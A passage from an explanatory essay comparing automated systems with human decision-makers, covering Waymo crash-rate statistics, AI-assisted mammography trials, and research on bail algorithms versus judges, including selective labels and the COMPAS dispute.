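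The analysis began with 977 incidents from all companies. Removing those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened under manual control left 736. The analysis classed 159 of these as crashes that a person would, or might, have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the 159 over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

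This judgement about reporting greatly affects the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample of 736, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate directly with the human police reports would make Waymo look 80% worse than people. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would report would make it look 88% better. The researchers' figure of 68% includes the doubtful cases, which is more cautious.

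The rate ratio in the table is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 favours Waymo.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
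| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The advantage is clearest in crashes that depend mostly on how the Waymo drives, such as hitting the car in front, and smaller when another driver rear-ends a Waymo. Waymo's longer record has the same pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

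The two analyses differ on individual cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, while the rates in Teoh and colleagues' paper give 76% and 77%. Much of the difference comes from the human crash rates used for San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its taxis use. Waymo's method should match the taxis' driving conditions better, but its result depends more on the company's modelling.

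Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 cars in Teoh and colleagues' count, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect across several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. Among automated vehicles with someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a good reply because it removes the effect of occupancy without modelling.

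The companies write the crash accounts, and this weakness is harder to remove. Jang had a language model read the accounts to identify which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text. They also had to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

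### Crashes too rare to compare

Deaths are what people fear most from a self-driving car, and they are the hardest outcome to compare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet drives *m* miles without a death. If its true rate were the human one, *λ*, the chance of such a clean record would be *e* to the power −*λm*. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, this chance has to be 5% or less:

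$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

If one death occurred in that distance, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total, because the upper limit on the expected number of deaths would rise from 3.0 to 4.7. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

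The national rate is also the wrong comparison for a city taxi fleet, because it covers all kinds of road and counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, on the kinds of road that Waymo used. At that rate, the required distance falls to about 136 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same record.

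By June 2026 Waymo had driven over five times as far. At the same human rate, drivers would be expected to be involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo could show that it was safer if it had been involved in only one, but not if it had been involved in two, even if other drivers caused both. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths as a separate category.

The calculation also assumes that the same system drove every mile. But Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times, so the older miles are weaker evidence about the current cars. A bad update could raise the risk long before the increase was visible in the total.

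Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to count, so researchers use them as a substitute for deaths. This is reasonable if the same failures cause mild and severe crashes. A car that avoided almost all minor collisions but sometimes failed to see a pedestrian at high speed would look safer on these measures than it was.

### The average driver or an attentive one

Human crash rates include crashes by drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA objects to the human standard in the headline of *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), takes the opposite view in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect automated cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

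The choice between average and attentive drivers as the standard matters most for a system that is only slightly safer than average. Suppose drivers are impaired or distracted for 10% of all miles, and crash five times as often on those miles as on the rest. If attentive drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is 1.4. A fleet 20% safer than average would have 1.12, which is worse than an attentive driver. A fleet 68% safer would have 0.45. Attentive drivers could match that only if more than two thirds of human crashes would disappear once everyone paid attention.

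Nobody can check this directly, because no public record shows how many miles people drive while attentive. Waymo uses a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the road to test how its cars avoid particular collisions, but says that, for the same reason, it can't turn this into a crash rate. The British draft has the same problem, because it calls for any comparison with human drivers to use data representative of people who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules.

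Comparing a robotaxi with the average driver shows whether injuries will fall if it replaces a typical car journey. The attentive driver is a better standard for approving a design, since a manufacturer shouldn't get credit for being safer than drunk drivers. A regulator could reasonably require both, and the two aims of the British Act come close to this.

### Testing software on stored images or on patients

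Researchers can randomly assign people to one system or the other in medicine, which is hard to do in driving. But most comparisons between AI and doctors have been reader studies, in which both examine the same stored images. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) used 2,652 breast X-rays that 101 radiologists had already read for earlier studies. The software scored 0.840 and the average radiologist 0.814 on the ranking measure used for court risk scores, where 0.5 is chance. The software did better than 61% of the radiologists.

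About a quarter of those X-rays came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening the share is well under 1%, so a flag is much less likely to be right. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Then 73% of the flags are right if 25% of the women have cancer, but fewer than 5% are right if 0.6% do. Radiologists may also read differently when they know that the set contains many cancers and that their answers won't affect any patient's care.

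A reader study also compares software alone with a doctor alone, but clinics seldom have to choose between the two. The Swedish MASAI trial tested radiologists and software working together. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each X-ray a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

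The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. It is a good measure of harm because it includes cancers that the screening missed. Gommers, Lång and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
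| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that test. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. But the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, so the method could still be valuable where radiologists are scarce.

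Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be dangerous cancers that doctors caught years early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led only to unnecessary treatment. Later screening rounds can help distinguish between these explanations. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the next round should find fewer cancers in the group screened with AI.

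### A biopsy or a panel of doctors

The reference standard limits what such comparisons can show. In cancer studies it is usually a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope. Because this result doesn't come from the doctors being compared with the software, a study can show that the software was right when they were wrong. But doctors take biopsies mainly where they already suspect cancer. If the software flags a spot that every radiologist thought harmless, nobody may take a sample, and the study may record a false alarm even if the spot is cancer. MASAI reduced this problem by following the women until the next screening, by which time a missed cancer would often have become detectable.

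For many conditions, no test can settle the diagnosis, so researchers use the judgment of a panel of specialists as the correct answer. Gulshan and colleagues (2016) tested software for diabetic eye disease against the majority opinion of seven or eight ophthalmologists. If most of the panel make the same mistake, that mistake is counted as correct. If the panel were wrong about 6 images in 100, software that was always right would score 94%, while software that made the same mistakes as the panel could score 100%. Comparison with a panel can therefore show that software agrees with specialists, but not that it is better than they are.

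### Who bears the remaining risk

A lower average risk can hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%. The British draft is meant to prevent this by having vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

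The evidence on Waymo's safety is least settled for cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found 3 cyclist crashes, against 2.5 expected at the human rate, which is too few to show either safety or danger. Waymo's larger data set has 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, against 65 expected, a reduction of 86%. The expected number depends on where the human rate comes from, and Teoh and colleagues' rate for whole urban areas would predict only about 14 over the same distance. Much of the difference is probably because cyclists are more common in the dense districts where Waymo's taxis work, so the true expected number is probably nearer 65. Neither comparison suggests that Waymo has made cyclists worse off.

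These figures separate pedestrians from cyclists, but not children from adults or people with dark skin from people with light skin. Evidence on those differences comes from tests of detection software. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and at night it differed between women and men. A 2023 draft also reported a miss rate about 7.5 points higher for people with darker skin, but the later version emphasizes age.

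The gap between children and adults may not carry over to commercial robotaxis. These were research detectors looking at single camera images, in which a child fills fewer pixels than an adult. A robotaxi also has radar and laser sensors and follows each person over many frames. These differences make a smaller gap plausible but don't demonstrate it. Crash reports that recorded the age of injured pedestrians would be a better test, if they came with an estimate for human drivers on the same streets.

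Researchers can also measure how doctors' accuracy differs between groups of patients. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) showed images of skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 general doctors. The dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the general doctors 19%, and both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from an AI system raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but widened the gap in the general doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin.

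Measured safety also depends on how the correct answers were established. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested skin disease software on 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, and found that it did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Dermatologists who judged the images by eye also did worse on dark skin, so using their judgments as the correct answers could have hidden part of the software's failure. Further training on more varied images closed the software's gap between light and dark skin.

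A wider gap does not always mean that someone is worse off. If a tool raised doctors' accuracy from 20% to 30% on light skin and from 16% to 22% on dark skin, the gap would double while both groups of patients gained. Withdrawing the tool would harm both. If accuracy on dark skin instead fell from 16% to 14%, average accuracy could still rise, but patients with dark skin would be worse off while others gained. Telling these cases apart requires a separate human baseline for each group and a sample large enough to measure it.

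## Comparing algorithms with judges when some outcomes are never seen

Comparing an algorithm with a judge is unusually hard because nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have returned to court if released. When a radiologist misses a cancer, by contrast, the mistake usually comes to light later because the patient falls ill.

Most of the research is about bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return, require a deposit, or order detention. A defendant who can't pay the deposit usually stays in jail. Some courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime.

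### Three obstacles

Suppose the records of 100 defendants show the same age, charge and criminal history. A judge releases 60 of them, and 6 fail to appear in court. The judge detains the other 40, of whom 16 would have failed to appear. The failure rate would have been 22% if all 100 had been released, but it is 10% in the court's data, which include outcomes only for the 60 who were.

Researchers call this problem selective labels because the data include an outcome only if a person made a certain decision, in this case to release the defendant. A researcher who assumed that the 10% rate also held for the detained defendants would expect 4 of them to fail, when 16 would, and might conclude that the judge had jailed them for little reason. The researcher would also expect an algorithm that recommended releasing all 100 defendants to lead to 10 failures, when it would lead to 22.

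Missing outcomes are a problem only when the algorithm is more lenient than the person. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could check the repayment records to see who was right, but it had no records for loans that the model would have approved and an officer refused, because those loans were never made.

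Selective labels would do little harm if judges detained people at random. About 13 of the 60 released defendants would then fail, close to the true rate. The 10% figure is too low because the judge knew something that the records omit. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of cases in Harris County, Texas, looked for such gaps by reading the judges' justifications. It found forms with errors, criminal histories that left out offences in other counties, and details that came up only at the hearing. In one case, the judge granted release partly because the defendant had been in custody elsewhere, which the court data did not show.

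*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that predictions based only on the records may be badly biased. The bias is worst when the judge assesses risk well, because such a judge releases the safer defendants and jails the riskier ones. The released cases then understate the risk of the jailed defendants, which makes a lenient algorithm look safer than it is.

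Judges may also have aims other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, mention judges who care especially about violent crime or about racial inequity. Suppose a judge releases a risky defendant who has young children, and the defendant misses court. The judge may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that jail would do more harm.

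This obstacle is larger in sentencing, where judges also consider retribution and deterrence. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk tool that recommended some offenders for alternatives to prison. In a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Stevenson and Doleac used a simulation to estimate that always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The same assumption turned 22% into 10% in the example above, so the real increase in reoffending could be larger. Stevenson and Doleac treat their simulation as tentative.

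### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 variables and an undisclosed formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

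Both sides' figures were right. The base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so by Chouldechova's formula the score could not be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal error rates.

The dispute did not settle whether COMPAS was fairer than a judge. Nobody had measured the same error rates for judges' predictions in Broward County, and the data left out people who stayed locked up. Reoffending was also measured by new arrests, which are an imperfect sign of new crimes.

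### Laboratory comparisons

A laboratory experiment avoids the three obstacles by giving people and the algorithm the same task. Researchers choose past defendants whose outcomes they know, show participants a short description of each, and ask whether that defendant will reoffend. Participants have no reason to consider anything except the prediction, and they see only that description.

Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with online workers who had little or no experience of criminal justice. A typical participant was right about 63% of the time, a majority vote of 20 participants 67%, and COMPAS 65%. *Psychological AI* treats this as evidence that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid workers.

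Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the experiment's design favored the participants by telling them after each prediction whether it was right. A judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant came to court, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done.

Immediate feedback can raise accuracy even if people become no better at distinguishing defendants who will reoffend from those who won't. Suppose 20% of the defendants in an experiment reoffend, and a participant starts by randomly guessing that half of them will, which is right 50% of the time. After a few dozen corrections, the participant may notice that most defendants don't reoffend and start predicting that nobody will, which would be right 80% of the time. Studies without immediate feedback, including one by Lin and colleagues (2020), found considerably lower human accuracy.

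The participants also didn't have to pick out the relevant facts themselves. The researchers had chosen a few facts that are relevant to reoffending, and they showed every participant the same few about every defendant. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a real judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments that follow no common format.

But a tidy description can also put people at a disadvantage, because it leaves out anything useful that a judge would have noticed in the courtroom. The experiments are good evidence about how well untrained people predict from a short list of facts, but poor evidence about judges, whose accuracy they could overstate or understate.

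### Using judges of differing leniency

Researchers can study real judges in New York City, where shift schedules largely determine which judge hears a case. Judges who share a courtroom therefore see similar defendants. Some of them release many more people than others, and the outcomes of those extra releases provide some of the missing data.

Suppose a more lenient colleague of the judge in the earlier example sees another 100 defendants of the same kind and releases 80, of whom 13 fail to appear. With only the stricter judge's data, the true failure rate could be from 6%, if none of the 40 detained defendants would have failed to appear, to 46%, if all of them would have. The lenient judge's data narrow the range to 13% to 33%.

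Researchers can get a single estimate by extending the trend. The failure rate among released defendants was 10% when a judge released 60 and about 16% when a judge released 80. Extending a straight line through these two points to 100 releases gives 22.5%, close to the true 22%. The estimate is this close because the invented numbers lie almost on a line. Real data may follow a curve, and the estimate is less certain if no judge releases nearly everyone.

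Leniency also allows a direct test of the algorithm. From a group of defendants with varied records, the algorithm starts with the 80 whom the lenient judge released and detains the 20 with the highest predicted risk. This leaves 60 releases, as many as the strict judge made, all with known outcomes. If fewer of them failed than of the strict judge's 60, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to detain beyond those the lenient judge detained.

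Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare New York judges with an algorithm built from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers had no comparable releases to learn from in those cases. They therefore repeated the simulation under several assumptions about how much riskier those defendants were than their records suggested.

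In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court. For example, if judges jailed 1,000 people and 1,000 released defendants failed to appear, the city could use the algorithm to cut the failures to about 750 or the number jailed to about 580, but not both. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

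The pattern of decisions suggests where judges go wrong. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave a lot of weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

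Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. Following this model's predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did, probably because the model copied how judges usually weigh the recorded facts and left out variation from case to case. If that variation had mostly reflected useful courtroom information, removing it should have made the decisions worse. The model would still copy any bias that the judges shared.

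The simulated gains depend on several assumptions. The people whom lenient judges jailed can't be far riskier than the simulations allowed. The judges must mainly have wanted to prevent failures to appear and new arrests, which is reasonable because the law told them to consider only those risks. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the gains remained even if judges cared about defendants' jobs or marriages. The court must also follow the algorithm every time, which no American court does. The figures are therefore best read as the most that such an algorithm could achieve.

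### Testing judges without knowing their aims

A researcher can weaken the assumption about aims by asking whether any reasonable set of aims could explain a judge's decisions. Rambachan (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*.

Suppose a judge handles two groups of young defendants, one with bad records and one with good records. In the group with bad records, 40% of those the judge releases fail to appear. In the group with good records, data from more lenient judges show that at most 25% of those the judge detains would have failed to appear. The people released from the first group are therefore riskier, on average, than the people detained from the second. Being lenient or strict towards young defendants can't explain this, because both groups are young. Private information can't explain it either, because a judge who used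 it well would have released the safer people and detained the riskier ones.

The test needs a limit on which facts can affect the judge's aims. If a judge could care about every detail of a record for its own sake, some set of aims could explain any decision. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, therefore repeated the test under different assumptions. In one version, no characteristic affected the judge's aims. In others, the defendant's race could affect them, either alone or together with age or with whether the charge was a felony.

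The study covered the 25 judges who heard the most New York cases between 2008 and 2013, about 243,000 cases in total. At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would fail to appear. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike, which agrees with what Kleinberg and colleagues found in the same data.

The 20% is a minimum because a judge who passes the test may still predict badly. The test resolves anything missing from the data in the judge's favor. The test could also wrongly fail a judge whose aims depend on a factor outside the assumed list. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to detain them.

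This work supports a narrower use of algorithms than the simulated gains might suggest. For the judges who made systematic mistakes, replacing their decisions with a statistical rule was at least as good as keeping them, under a range of views about how harmful jail is. When Rambachan replaced every judge's decisions, whether the rule did better depended on how one weighs jail against missed court dates. The data predate New York's 2019 bail reform, so the share of judges who make such mistakes may have changed since.

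### When judges override the algorithm

In practice, judges see a recommendation and can override it. An override might improve on the algorithm, because the judge has information that the algorithm doesn't use, or reintroduce the mistakes that the algorithm was meant to prevent. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured which was more common in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to give its judges risk scores.

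Researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate skill at prediction from leniency. If a judge differed from the algorithm only by releasing more people, still in order of predicted risk, the two would have the same rate of missed court dates and new arrests once the algorithm released equally many. A judge with a lower rate than the algorithm is better at predicting, and a judge with a higher rate is worse. The researchers could not observe what would have happened to people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released, so they estimated it by extending trends across judges of differing leniency.

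On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. But about 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. That is about six of the 62 judges studied, but the estimate allows for the possibility that some judges were lucky.

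The successful judges used the recorded facts much as the others did, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues concluded that the successful judges did better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, they trained a new model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The successful judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges do worse than a model of their own decisions therefore seems to hold for most judges but not for the best ones.

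The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, becoming more likely to detain other defendants who posed little risk. In a survey, they put far more importance than the successful judges did on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

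A court could in principle let only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would have trouble identifying them in advance. Their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, and the one notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. To tell which judges were best, a court would need a long record of each judge's decisions and a method for dealing with selective labels.

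Overrides can also be biased. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who departed from the sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. The tool also influenced judges less over time, which is evidence against the common fear that judges will come to follow such advice without thinking.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that directly tested whether a score helps judges. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant without a deposit or to set cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

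| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation was harsher | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score agreed with it 70% of the time, which is similar to the rate in cases where the judge did not see it. Showing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

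Selective labels affect this trial too, since nobody knows what defendants with cash bail would have done without it. But random assignment makes it possible to measure the difference between the two groups. Suppose that in each group 80 of every 100 defendants would behave well if released. Without the score, the judge releases 62 of the 80 and needlessly sets bail for 18. With the score, the judge releases 65 and needlessly sets bail for 15. The researchers can count the 62 and the 65. They can't see the 80, but they know that it is about the same in both groups, so they know that needless bail fell by 3. In symbols, if *r* is the share of defendants whom the judge releases and who behave well, and *w* is the share who face needless bail, then

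$$r_{\text{shown}} + w_{\text{shown}} = r_{\text{hidden}} + w_{\text{hidden}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{\text{shown}} - w_{\text{hidden}} = r_{\text{hidden}} - r_{\text{shown}}$$

Showing the score made no significant difference to the judge's errors. This held for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for men, women, white and non-white defendants. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

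### What if the algorithm had decided alone?

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the score alone, but the data still put bounds on how well the score could have done. In the cases where the judge did not see the score, its recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision 195 times. The judge released all of those defendants, so their outcomes are known. The judge's decision was harsher 89 times, and those outcomes are unknown.

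Across the whole trial, the rate of new violent crime was about 5%. If the same rate held among the 195, about 10 committed a violent crime and 185 did not. The recommendation would have been right about the 10 and wrong about the 185, so it would have made 175 more errors than the judge. Even if it was right about all 89 unknown cases, it would still have made 86 more errors than the judge, a difference of about 9% of all cases.

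The same calculation is much less decisive for new crimes of any kind, which had a rate of about 25%. Following the recommendation would then produce about 97 more errors than the judge made on the known cases, and could produce as many as 89 fewer on the unknown ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more exact version of this reasoning, which combines both halves of the trial and allows for sampling error. They found that following the score alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and that its overall error rate was significantly higher for violent crime.

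The conclusion also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, needless bail had to be only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below those values, it was unclear whether the judge or the score was better. The score was not clearly better at any value tested, from 0.01 to 100.

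These results don't necessarily contradict the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues held either the number of people jailed or the amount of crime fixed, whereas the Wisconsin score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge set it in about 25%. Much of the score's disadvantage could therefore come from a strict threshold instead of poor predictions, and a version with a more lenient threshold might do better. The Wisconsin score was also a simple sum of points, while the New York algorithm was a flexible model.

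Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide each case from the same information the score used. It too was harsher than the judge, and it set needless bail substantially more often in every group. The researchers told it to weigh the risks of jail against those of release but gave it no data on how often defendants fail. Today's models are much stronger and might make better use of the same facts, but they would still lack anything the judge learned only at the hearing.

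The trial has other limits. Its results come from one county and from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the full trial. The analysis also counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved after an ordinary release, even though some defendants pay the deposit, go home, and may still commit a crime.

Other studies have found that scores do affect judges' decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which only some bail cases came with a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges risk less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. The finding is compatible with the Wisconsin result, because a score could make judges more willing to release people without helping them choose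 whom to release.

A review of 22 observational studies, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found small reductions in both jailing and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The Wisconsin trial is stronger evidence about accuracy, though it may have missed a benefit that a larger trial with many judges could find.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

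Anyone who builds a bail algorithm has to decide how to treat detained defendants in the training data. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared five options on 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. The rest were recorded as having appeared, but only because they were in jail.

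The options give very different answers for the 100 identical defendants from the start of this section, whose true failure rate is 22%.

| Treatment of the 40 detained defendants | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as having appeared | 6% |
| Count them as failures | 46% |
| Leave them out | 10% |
| Leave them out and give similar released defendants more weight | 10% |
| Give them the average outcome of similar released defendants | 10% |

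The last two options do no better than leaving the detained defendants out, even though they are the most sophisticated. Both assume that released and detained people with the same records carry the same risk, which is false in this example. Giving some released defendants more weight also barely changed the predictions in the Pennsylvania data.

Steging and Zbiegień trained three types of model with each option and found that the option affected the predictions more than the type of model did. They could not tell which option was most accurate without the missing outcomes. Even for released defendants, all the models predicted poorly, scoring below 12 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. The study is therefore better evidence that these choices matter than of how a good algorithm would behave.

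The choice also matters legally, because a defendant can challenge a false record of a missed court date but can't show what would have happened after a release that never took place. Steging and Zbiegień suggest that developers test how much the results depend on the missing outcomes by using the two extreme options, counting all the detained defendants as having appeared or all as having missed court. In the example, this gives a range of 6% to 46%, which contains the true value but is too wide to be much use by itself.

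Sometimes one algorithm is better than another whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a court's current algorithm would detain 50 people in each of two equally large groups, but judges released all of them, and 45 of each 50 came to court. A new algorithm that released these people and treated everyone else the same would make 40 fewer errors in each group and leave the gap between the groups' release rates unchanged. The missing outcomes of people the judges jailed don't affect the comparison, because both algorithms treat those people the same way.

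*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The method checks whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If not, it constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, where fairness means similar rates of detention or release. This could matter in American employment cases, where a practice that harms one group more than others can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data, so it is unclear how often courts or employers use an algorithm that the method could show to be inferior.

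## What a model learns from past human decisions

Selective labels also affect how much human bias a model picks up from past decisions. Whether a model repeats the bias in those decisions, a danger often summarised as "bias in, bias out", depends on what it predicts. A model that predicts the decisions themselves will copy their bias, but one that predicts what happened to the people selected can end up favouring the group that the decision-makers treated worse.

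### Three models from the same police searches

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, work this out for police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. An officer estimates the chance of finding something, using facts that go into the records, such as the time and place, and others that don't, such as how nervous the pedestrian seems. An unbiased officer searches anyone whose estimated risk reaches a threshold *c*. A biased officer lowers the threshold for Black pedestrians by an amount *τ*, which measures the bias. The officer therefore searches when

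$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, U, R] \ge c - \tau R$$

*Y* is 1 if the pedestrian carries contraband and 0 otherwise. *X* stands for the facts the officer recorded, and *U* stands for what the officer noticed but did not record. *R* is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The left side is the chance that the pedestrian carries contraband, given everything the officer knows.

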